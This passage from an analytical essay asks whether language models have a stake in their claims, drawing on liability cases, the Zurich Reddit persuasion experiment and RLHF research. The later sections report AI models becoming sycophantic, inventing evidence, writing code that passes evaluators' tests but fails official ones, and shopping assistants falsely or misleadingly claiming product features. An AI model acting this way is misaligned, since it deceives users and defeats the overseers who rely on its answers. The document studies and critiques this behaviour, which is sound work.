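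In most of these experiments, half the statements are lies, a design that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. Ordinary conversation probably contains far fewer lies. If 100 of every 1,000 statements were lies, and people judged them as accurately as in the experiments, listeners who relied on demeanour would catch 47 lies but also disbelieve 351 true statements, more than seven for every lie caught.

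*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) discusses the explanation that people miss lies because they look for the wrong signs. There may also be very little to notice. Researchers have examined 158 possible behavioural signs of lying, and most had no connection with it. Few people seem to be unusually good at detecting lies, either. *Lie defectives*, in Science News, reported on a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo looked at individual judges. The best scored about 75%, no more than the luckiest would have scored by guessing.

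Accountability cues have an advantage over demeanour because a listener can check many of them without having to guess what the speaker is thinking. A homeowner may not be able to tell that a builder is lying about her roof, but she can find out how long he has had an office in the town and call some of his previous customers. However, listeners often accept these cues without checking them.

### A business card, an unsigned post and a guru

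Mercier was walking home from university when a respectable-looking man told him that he was a doctor at the local hospital, had lost his wallet, and urgently needed twenty euros for a cab. The man gave Mercier a business card and said that his secretary would send the money back if Mercier called the number. Mercier gave him the twenty euros, but there was no such doctor or secretary.

The man offered Mercier a way to find him. A real card would have made the lie risky, since Mercier could have complained to the hospital, and it was fairly sensible to trust a man who seemed willing to take that risk. But a printed card costs next to nothing and commits nobody unless the details are real, so Lachmann and colleagues would not expect it to be a reliable signal. Mercier could have called the number first, but the man said he was in a hurry. The story still gives some support to premise 2, because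 the man presumably forged an accountability cue expecting it to work.

An anonymous text has fewer cues that its writer could fake. Suppose someone posts anonymously on a forum that a certain heat pump always fails in its third winter. Readers don't know the writer's record or interests, and they won't meet him. He can write "I am certain", but if he is wrong, they have no one to blame. The fictional advisers in the weight-guessing study were in a similar position because they had nothing to lose, and participants who couldn't check still followed the confident ones. But the experimenters had told participants that the advisers had better photographs, which was a good reason to listen regardless of any penalty.

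Leaving out a name doesn't always remove accountability. Readers can hold a newspaper responsible for an unsigned editorial. Altay and colleagues found that media outlets as well as individuals lost trust over false stories. A pseudonymous reviewer with ten years of careful posts also has a reputation to protect. Readers need to be able to recognize the same source across claims so that they can withdraw their trust from it later.

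A guru presents nearly the opposite problem. Everybody knows his name, his followers see him often, and he has a huge reputation to lose, so by the formula he should be very honest. But his reputation may have long outgrown his proven record, and most of his followers trust him because others do. If his claims are too vague to be proved wrong, or if followers blame themselves when one fails, there is almost no chance of catching him, so the fear of losing his reputation won't keep him honest. Unlike the business card, his reputation is a genuine cue, since he would lose a lot if he were found out.

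Tenney and colleagues describe earlier experimental work by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, who found that people with a confident manner gained status in a group and kept it after the others had seen clear evidence of their poor performance. These people were far from being gurus, but the finding shows that a reputation can survive evidence that ought to reduce it.

### How much vigilance depends on these cues

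None of these experiments measures how much vigilance depends on accountability. Some of it clearly doesn't, including much of content vigilance. A listener can also follow an expert because the expert knows more, as some of Vullioud's participants did. When Sah and colleagues' participants could see for free whether advice was right, they adjusted their estimates to the adviser's accuracy, and the adviser's confidence made no reliable difference. Accountability cues should therefore matter most when listeners can't check a claim and don't know the speaker's record, but know something about who the speaker is and what he might lose. People are often in that position with tradesmen, new colleagues and professional advisers.

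Premise 2 is partly established for such cases. Listeners penalise speakers who committed themselves and were wrong, and they are more easily persuaded by speakers who commit themselves. It is less clear that the penalty explains the persuasion. Most of these experiments used short invented stories or laboratory games and measured the penalty after participants had learned of the mistake. They don't show that listeners think about the penalty when deciding whether to believe a speaker, and the people who bought less information about confident advisers didn't act as if they expected to have to penalise them.

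The cues also fail regularly among humans, when speakers forge them, hint instead of stating, or have reputations that no mistake can damage. This needn't make people gullible overall. Mercier (2021), in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, argues that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or argues well. But these failures do affect the comparison in the argument's conclusion, because human persuaders range from the neighbour who will hear about a bad heat pump every winter, who is about as accountable as they get, to the man with the business card, who was hardly accountable at all.

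## What a language model stakes when it makes a claim

The neighbour who gives bad advice about a heat pump suffers for it himself, whereas any loss from a chatbot's bad advice falls on somebody else. Premise 3 is that a language model's output lacks the stake that keeps human speakers mostly honest. This could be true because nobody loses anything when the output is false, or because the people who do lose have little reason to care about one answer among millions.

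A loss can function as a human reputation does only if it depends on the particular claim, because otherwise it gives nobody a reason to get that claim right. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that a 6-kilowatt heat pump will warm her house, for example, the loss must result from that error. To serve as an accountability cue as well, the loss must be visible to the reader.

| Who might lose | What they might lose | Does it depend on this claim? | Can she see it? |
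|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot, within the conversation | Her trust, which may not matter to it | Yes | She sees an apology at most |
| The model version | Developers may retrain or retire it | Hardly ever | No |
| The product's name | Users' goodwill | Only if many users meet the same error | She knows the name, but rarely its record on heat pumps |
| The developer | Sales, and occasionally a lawsuit | Seldom | Partly |
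| A business that runs the chatbot on its own website | Custom and compensation | Yes | Usually |
| A person who passes the answer on | Reputation, or a fine | Yes | Only if the person signs it |

### Correction without punishment

If the woman goes back and complains that her house is cold, the chatbot will probably say it is sorry. Between people, an apology expresses remorse, takes responsibility and repairs trust. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz say in *Chatbot apologies* that a chatbot produces the same words because people say such things, and they doubt that it is the kind of agent that can apologise. Her complaint won't damage the chatbot's reputation with the next customer.

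Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that nothing can make an assertion unless the people it deals with can sanction it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, break this requirement into three conditions: listeners must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People can track how reliable a chatbot is. Training on human approval may also make a model sensitive to this tracking, since raters' judgments of its credibility shape its later answers. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so they doubt that losing credibility can make a chatbot worse off.

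They illustrate this with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to complaints, but nobody would say the complaints had punished it. A low score during a model's training is a penalty in much the same weak sense.

It isn't obvious that a listener should mind if a model doesn't care about being wrong. Proper recalibration improves its answers either way, as it does a thermometer's readings. The important difference is that a person who fears being caught has a reason to check each claim before making it, even if nobody has ever challenged it. Recalibration comes after someone has noticed an error, and it improves other answers only as far as the correction carries over to them.

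A chatbot's record of past accuracy may belong to a version that the user no longer has, and users often can't tell how much of that record still applies. The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), calls specific chatbots "moving targets" because engineers may adjust one between two conversations. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly ridiculed, the engineers may have made it more reliable in general or may have only patched that one answer.

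### The case that nobody stands behind the text

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT writes that when a speaker stakes her reputation on a claim, listeners track her reliability separately for each subject, and for guesses as opposed to firm statements. They also ask where she got her information. If Carol says that Alice is a liar and Bob says that Alice is a cheat, they sound like two independent witnesses, but a listener who asks may learn that both heard it from Eve. TsviBT thinks readers can't make these checks on text from a language model, because it consists of near-consensus summaries without sources and has no author to question.

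Williams and Bayne point out that advanced chatbots defend their statements, explain them and retract them when shown to be wrong, as people expect of someone who asserts something. But their answers to follow-up questions can be as unreliable as the original statement. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases. The cases did not exist, and Magnus notes that ChatGPT could not consult a database. Many assistants can now search for sources, which makes this failure less likely, but users still have to open a source to find out whether it supports the answer.

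Kubsch argues that Mercier's confidence in human vigilance may not extend to machines because a model's answer has no speaker behind it. In his view, the answer draws on more sources than the model can name and comes from no one whose interests the reader could weigh, so "nothing real remains" for source vigilance.

Kubsch thinks readers still judge the source, by imagining a speaker from the tone and fluency of the text and from their ideas of what an expert sounds like. A reader who thinks of science as certain and technical may imagine an expert she has no standing to question, while a reader from a community that science has harmed may read the same words and imagine someone to distrust. Either may reach a verdict without examining the claim. Kubsch predicts that when a claim is beyond a reader's knowledge, a well-calibrated reader will take it to someone who can check it or suspend judgment,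 while others will judge it by the speaker they imagine. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction yet.

Citations partly restore a reader's ability to trace a claim to its source, but an invented reference looks exactly like a real one. Kubsch cites a check that found 44.5% of references were fabricated in research proposals an advanced model drafted without access to the literature.

Magnus reaches a similar conclusion by examining five methods that people use to judge claims online, which he first listed in a 2009 article about Wikipedia. Readers can ask whether the source has authority, whether it is written in an expert's style, whether the claim is plausible, whether the source is right about things they already know, and whether other sources agree. He thinks all five work badly on chatbots. Expert style normally goes with some expertise, because people tend to learn a subject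 while learning to talk about it, but a model can produce the style without the knowledge. Implausible content can expose a bad answer, as when he got a reply from ChatGPT that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Plausible content is only weak evidence that an answer is right, since a chatbot's wording does not reliably distinguish a guess from a firm claim. Checking for agreement by asking several chatbots is little better than asking one.

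Magnus's most interesting argument is about checking a source against what one already knows. If a human expert is right about everything a reader can check, it would be an odd coincidence for the expert's knowledge to run out exactly where the reader's does. Magnus found that ChatGPT, by contrast, could describe the philosophical problem of inductive risk quite well and then give a wrong account of the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. His examples come from a 2023 model, and later models may get them right. But the argument depends on how a model's errors are distributed, and a model that makes fewer errors could still make them in unexpected places.

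Magnus argues less convincingly that a chatbot can't be an authority because it models only language, not the world. Williams and Bayne describe experiments on two models in which researchers found internal patterns that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers altered these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Premise 3 still applies to the chatbot, though, because a system could represent the facts very accurately and still lose nothing when its output is false.

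### Whose claim it is

When philosophers ask whether a machine can assert anything, they are partly asking who answers for its output. Green and Michel (2022) write in *What Might Machines Mean?* that a person who asserts something commits herself to its truth, and that others may accuse her of error if it is false and of something worse if she had no grounds for it. They suggest that some machines can make assertions on behalf of someone else, who is then committed to their truth.

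The idea goes back to Nickel (2013). *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* compares the case to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for the request. Green and Michel imagine robot police officers on a German road that stop speeding drivers, ask about the circumstances and choose between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. On their account, when such a robot tells a driver that he was speeding, the police department has told him so. As far as they knew, no such machine existed. Their account covers only statements within what the department has committed itself to, so it leaves open who is responsible when a machine announces a rule that the department never made.

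Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no one in the father's position. Nobody at the developer wrote, read or endorsed the answer about the heat pump. They accept that the idea has more appeal where an organisation uses a chatbot to speak for it and endorses its output in advance, but they think it faces a dilemma even there. If the machine merely relays the organisation's words, the account ignores what makes a chatbot different from a recorded announcement. If it works out what the organisation would say, it is making claims of its own, and how it can do so still needs explaining. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that commitments in speech run from one party to another. A customer who relied on a statement has a grievance against whoever made it to her, and the chatbot's owner may not be that party.

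Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters", somewhere between an answering machine and an adult. A toddler who replies "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is doing something like asserting, though she may not meet all the conditions. They observe that losing credibility isn't really bad for a toddler either, yet people correct her and trust her more as she becomes more reliable. The description is sensible, but it largely concedes premise 3. The comparison is also limited because adults know to expect little from a toddler, while a chatbot can write like a heating engineer.

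Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, recommends avoiding such disputes by treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses wherever the comparison helps. The comparison is less helpful for stakes, where it has to include the companies as well as the machine.

### What the companies can lose

The chatbot has the least to lose from a false claim, but its developer may have more at stake than any neighbour. Testers ask models more questions than any human expert will ever face. Many people use the same assistant every day and can easily switch to a rival if it keeps failing them. Developers compete partly on reliability, so a reputation for inventing facts could lose them a great deal of business. Chatbots also leave a written record of what they told the user, which makes a false statement much easier to prove than a neighbour's spoken remark.

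The public record may be better than the record for human advisers. Few patients know how often their doctor is wrong, but Kubsch cites an audit in which physicians judged between 5% and 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions to be unsafe. Someone who uses an assistant every day for the same kind of task, such as spreadsheet formulas, also has good evidence of her own about how reliable it is at that task, though Magnus doubts that such evidence applies to other topics. So Kubsch goes too far when he says that source vigilance has nothing real left to work on, because a reader can consider which company made the product, how that company earns its money and how the product has performed.

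Under the repeated-dealing formula, the developer has a lot of future business to protect and a good chance of being caught in a common error. But its incentive to get a particular answer right depends on how common the error is. Suppose a subscriber is worth £200 to the developer, users notice one false answer in ten, and one in a hundred of those who notice cancels. Each false answer costs the developer 20p on average. An error that appears in a million answers costs £200,000 and is worth fixing. An error about an obscure model of heat pump that appears in 50 answers costs £10, which doesn't justify a day's work. A heat pump installer who makes the same mistake could lose a customer for good.

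A pump installer's loss from a wrong claim depends on the particular customer and pump, while a model developer's loss depends on the model's answers as a whole. The developer's reputation therefore offers some reassurance to a reader with a common question but much less to one with an unusual question, and she may not know which kind she has.

A lawsuit can make a company pay for a single answer from its chatbot. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. This was false, as another page of the website showed, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February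 2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and held the company responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision is limited evidence about language models because it does not establish what kind of program the chatbot was. Rulings of this small-claims tribunal also do not bind other courts, but a German appeal court has since taken the same view. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for misleading commercial statements its website's chatbot made to consumers, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The law firm sees the two cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website.

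Premise 3 is therefore false, or nearly so, for a business that lets a chatbot speak for it. The business can lose money over a single claim, and the customer can see whose website she is on. These rulings also go further than Green and Michel's account, because the chatbot had announced a refund policy that Air Canada did not have.

Developers of general-purpose chatbots are in a safer position. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The judge's reasons included OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong and the journalist's not having believed the statement. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) point out that the division of responsibility between developers and users also depends partly on the terms of use, which each developer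 writes for itself.

In human speech, confidence and commitment usually go together. A general warning at the bottom of a chatbot's screen separates them, because it lowers the developer's commitment to every answer while the chatbot's tone can stay just as confident. A reader who took both the warning and the tone seriously would not treat the tone as evidence of commitment.

### Blaming the machine

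People may think a machine has something at stake even when it doesn't. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Markus Kneer (2021) asked people to judge deceptive statements by robots and by humans. Participants were willing to say that a robot intended to deceive, called its statement a lie about as readily as a human's, and blamed it to a similar extent. Green and Michel cite the study as evidence that people will judge that a machine has acted immorally.

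That finding comes from invented stories about robots, and it shows what people say about a machine rather than how they treat it afterwards. Blaming a chatbot has no consequences for anyone unless the anger reaches a company. The study suggests it may not be obvious to people that the machine has nothing at stake, since they pass a judgment on it that normally comes with a penalty.

People can also direct their anger at the wrong company. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied how people respond to failures in government services. Participants who learned that one AI system had failed expected less of other AI systems too, and they generalised less when a human official failed. A careful developer may therefore lose trust because of a careless one's mistakes. This weakens deterrence, just as false gossip does.

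### The person who passes the text on

Someone who copies a chatbot's answer into an email and signs it takes on the stake in its claims. In the case of the invented citations, ChatGPT produced the falsehood, but the judge fined the two lawyers whose names were on the filing $5,000. TsviBT argues that people who publish such text shouldn't be able to excuse themselves later by saying a machine wrote it. TsviBT's reasoning is that they shouldn't post surprising claims they haven't checked, and that if they have checked them, they could write something better themselves.

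Readers have difficulty knowing whether anyone has checked a claim. A signature shows that a person will take the blame for errors, which gives that person a reason to check, but a hurried lawyer may still sign without checking. Unsigned text gives the reader even less assurance. *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations* (2025) uses the term "epistemic doppelgängers" for machine texts that readers can't distinguish from human ones, and warns that large-scale text generation hides who wrote what. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, describes a defamatory post that an AI bot published under the name MJ Rathbun. Search engines indexed the post, and journalists picked it up. The name looks like a person's, but it gives readers little help in holding anyone to account.

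Researchers at the University of Zurich gave machine accounts life histories and, from November 2024, ran them on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Over about four months, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a language model had written them. One comment was written as if by a male rape victim, another as if by a trauma counsellor, and another as if by a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators, whose rules required disclosure, made the experiment public in April 2025.

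The researchers said that they had reviewed each of these comments before it was posted. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Both were responding to the experiment itself, not to an error in any particular argument. If the "trauma counsellor" had quoted a false statistic, the account might have drawn an irritated reply, but nobody whom readers could identify would have lost anything.

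The stakes that readers could see were forged. A man who writes about his own rape seems to be making himself vulnerable, and a counsellor seems answerable to a profession. The invented lives worked much like the business card that fooled Mercier. A human could have told the same lies on Reddit at little risk, since most people there use pseudonyms, but he would still have faced the mental effort of lying that Michaelian emphasises. A model can invent a new life for every discussion almost effortlessly, and as far as anyone knows, it feels no discomfort in doing so.

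The researchers' draft paper reported that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as a human baseline, and that no forum user had voiced suspicion that the accounts were machines. The researchers decided not to publish after the complaints, so the figures have not been peer reviewed and outsiders can't check them against the data. They measured success by the "deltas" that users award when a comment has changed their view, which measure persuasion rather than accuracy. The draft compared comments tailored to the reader's inferred age, sex and politics with untailored ones. It did not compare the same arguments with and without an invented personal background, or with and without a label saying that a machine wrote them, so it doesn't show how much the false personal stakes contributed.

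## What training on human approval rewards and what it leaves unpunished

Approval training, like the Zurich experiment, judges a language model's answers by what a person thinks when reading them. Premise 4 is that such training rewards whatever convinces the person at that moment. A human persuader's claims are often tested later too, because someone who acts on bad advice may come back months afterwards to complain.

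### When a false claim costs something

Suppose a model writes that a 6-kilowatt heat pump will warm a house that needs 9 kilowatts. While the model is learning to predict text, training penalizes this error only if the text contradicts it. If most web pages make the same mistake, repeating it is the right prediction. When the model later learns to imitate sample exchanges, training penalizes the error only if whoever wrote them knew it was wrong.

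The rater is the first person to judge an answer that the model wrote itself. If she notices that 6 kilowatts is too small, she will probably choose the other answer, but if she misses the error, she may well prefer the wrong answer because it is clearer or friendlier. The reward model learns from such choices, so it will tend to give high scores to answers with the kinds of error that raters overlook, and usually nobody reads the answers it scores.

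The customer finds out the answer was wrong in January, when her house is cold. Her complaint may affect a later version of the model if the developer hears about it, but training has already rewarded the wrong answer. In the repeated-dealing formula, a rating is a single encounter, so the prospect of losing someone's future trust does not deter wrong answers.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that what a user gains from advice depends on what happens after she acts on it, while a rating depends on what the rater expects to happen. The answer helps form that expectation, so a model can earn a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making raters too optimistic about its advice.

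### How often a rater has to notice

In an invented example, a rater sees one of two answers about the heat pump. One is correct but hedged: the house probably needs about 9 kilowatts, though a surveyor should check. Raters approve it 70% of the time. The other says confidently that 6 kilowatts is enough. Raters approve it 90% of the time if they miss the error and 5% of the time if they notice it. If they notice with probability q, the wrong answer's approval rate is

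0.90(1 − q) + 0.05q = 0.90 − 0.85q.

Raters approve the wrong answer more than 70% of the time whenever q, the share of errors they catch, is below 0.20/0.85, or about 24%. If they catch one error in five, they approve the wrong answer 73% of the time, so training favours it.

Now suppose a human installer gives the wrong answer. Again, 20% of his customers notice at once, but another 50% find out during the first winter. By spring, his approval rate has fallen from 73% to about 31%, and he would have done much better with the hedged answer. The model gave the same answer to equally observant people, and its approval rate stayed higher only because they stopped judging it sooner.

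The result changes if the model can give an answer that is both correct and confident. Raters would presumably approve that answer about 90% of the time, so a wrong answer could at best match it and would do worse whenever someone noticed the error. The incentive to mislead is therefore strongest where the model can't work out the truth or where the truth is disappointing.

Some evidence supports the example's assumption that raters like confidence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long-winded. Chatbots can also sound surer than they should. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from snippets. ChatGPT was wrong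 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses, and it never declined to answer. The test can't show how much of this confidence came from approval training.

### Agreeing with the user

A user who holds a mistaken belief is unlikely to notice the error when a model repeats it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants for it, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

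To find out whether raters had encouraged models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published collection of ratings. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of that choice. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

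A further experiment tested the reward model from Claude 2's training on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time, probably in part because the corrections were so curt. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The flattering answers were unusually strong because the researchers had chosen the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts at each.

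Sharma and colleagues attribute only part of the sycophancy they found to approval training. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement stage of Claude 2's training, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised form of training with unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises this line of work, the direction in which a model drifts depends on whether, among the answers it would have given before training, those that endorse the user's view tend to earn more reward (a covariance).

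This idealised training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The answer's score is r, and a large β keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user in 30% of its answers, and agreeing answers score 0.2 points higher than the rest, so raters would choose the agreeing answer only 55% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model ends up agreeing 76% of the time. If β is 1, it agrees only 34% of the time. The numbers are invented, and real training only approximates this ideal, but the example shows how training can amplify a weak bias in the ratings.

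Raters may be less fond of agreement than Sharma and colleagues' results suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. They also found that raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers imagined that they had asked the questions. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote between two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

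Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user's claim deserved it. Where users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because people like agreement. They didn't train models on these ratings, so their figures can't show how much training would have amplified the bias.

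### Errors that raters miss

A rater who knows the subject can see when a model has endorsed a misconception, but errors in a long argument or a computer program are harder to find. Wen and colleagues tested whether approval training makes people worse at finding them. They trained one small model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another to write programs. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

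| Task | What earned reward in training | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A high score from a model of people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | A high score from a model of Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they hadn't become lazier. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained version's inventions more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with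 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem.

These results need a large qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward model in the reading task never received the passage, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded. The model being trained received only about the first 482 tokens, which in 86–88% of cases left out what it needed to answer the question. Wen, the original study's first author, told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text either, but those judges had other help.

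Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task with the full passage, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages short again, the model did little better than guessing. They found that the programming task also cut off about a third of the problems, but they didn't rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human evaluations.

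The critique fits the heat-pump example. Telling the truth was a good way to earn reward when the model could find it, but otherwise the model learned to sound right. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary training does, and better evidence about cases where neither the model nor its grader can find the answer. Such cases are not unusual, since a user may ask about a badly documented heat pump and a rater with a few minutes may have no manual to consult.

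### Telling shoppers what they want to hear

The assistant may also know a truth that would disappoint the user. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues trained small models as shopping assistants that could see each product's features. The customers, played by another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, saw only the price and had to ask about the rest. They rated the assistants before finding out whether the product had what they wanted. As training went on, their satisfaction rose while the actual value of their purchases fell, until they would have done better to buy nothing.

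*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same team, examined what the trained assistants told customers. It uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. The customer wanted a particular feature and would be most pleased if the cheapest product had it. When the assistant had no information about the feature, training raised the share of answers claiming that this product had it from 20.9% to 84.5%. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

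The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions and measured their beliefs by the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers. These beliefs changed much less than the models' claims did. Training seems to have left the models about as well informed as before but less likely to report what they believed. It also increased paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, and each instance did customers nearly twice as much harm as before training.

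The assistants were small models from 2023 and 2024, and the training had a single narrow aim. On two broader tests, their use of misleading language rose by only about 4 to 10 percentage points. The customers were also simulated, which limits what can be concluded about people, since a real shopper might have been more suspicious. But the experiment isolates the effect of timing well, because the raters gave their ratings shortly before they would have learned the truth.

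### Recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. The models did so at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average rate across all models was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate by about 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

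These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the messages were meant to tempt the models. A language model graded the responses, though it matched the majority judgment of three researchers on 92% of 299 examples. Maynard thinks making assistants less likely to lull their readers would mean giving up qualities that users value. Yet some models hardly ever agreed inappropriately, so a commercial product can apparently do without most of this kind of flattery. The test doesn't cover the fluency and warmth that also concern him.

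In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because of its sycophancy. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead people has affected released products, but they attribute this to training on feedback from users rather than paid raters. A paid rater can at least be neutral about a claim, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up may be rewarding an answer for taking her side. GPT-4o's flattery had consequences for OpenAI, but only after the model had reached the public.

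### What developers can check

Premise 4 would describe a model well if it were trained only on raters' impressions. Many developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, hire expert raters, give written principles to machine graders, and penalise dishonesty directly. Each method catches some false claims that an ordinary rater would miss.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This kind of reward suits mathematics, programming and questions about a document that the grader can consult. It could cover the heat-pump calculation if the user supplied the size and insulation of her house. But the check has to be thorough. The programming model in the main experiment also had an automatic check of two easy tests, and it learned to write bad programs that passed easy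 tests.

Expert raters notice more errors. If they caught half of the errors in the invented example, approval of the wrong answer would drop to 47.5%, well below the hedged answer's 70%. But experts also need enough time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had relevant experience and still missed many errors within the time limit. And even an expert can't know today whether a new model of pump will last for 15 years.

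Developers can use written principles to ask for honesty directly. Sharma and colleagues found that the Claude 2 reward model chose less sycophantic answers when they added a request for truthful responses to the conversation it was scoring. But the wording matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values such as empathy and supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

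They then trained a small model on each set of instructions and, for comparison, another on instructions that favoured the opposite value. The models trained to favour the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposite values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. A well-meant instruction can therefore make machine graders reward flattery, though they don't always do so.

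A direct penalty for dishonesty would apply when a model says something that conflicts with its own information. It might catch the shopping assistants that claimed a feature after reading that the product lacked it, but not a model that says 6 kilowatts is enough because its own information is wrong. Dishonesty is also hard to detect from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that reads this activity. In earlier research, a similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The new probe did little better than guessing on the approval-trained model, perhaps because that model had no internal sign that its code was wrong.

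These methods help least with claims that are contested or slow to verify. Nobody has an answer key for whether a city should subsidise heat pumps, or which of two friends was to blame for a quarrel. A grader can reward balance and good sources, but it still has to judge them by reading the response. Whether a heat pump will have been worth its price in ten years does have an answer, but developers can use it in training only if they wait for the outcome or simulate it. People often argue about such questions, so premise 4 is most accurate for many of the claims where persuasion matters.

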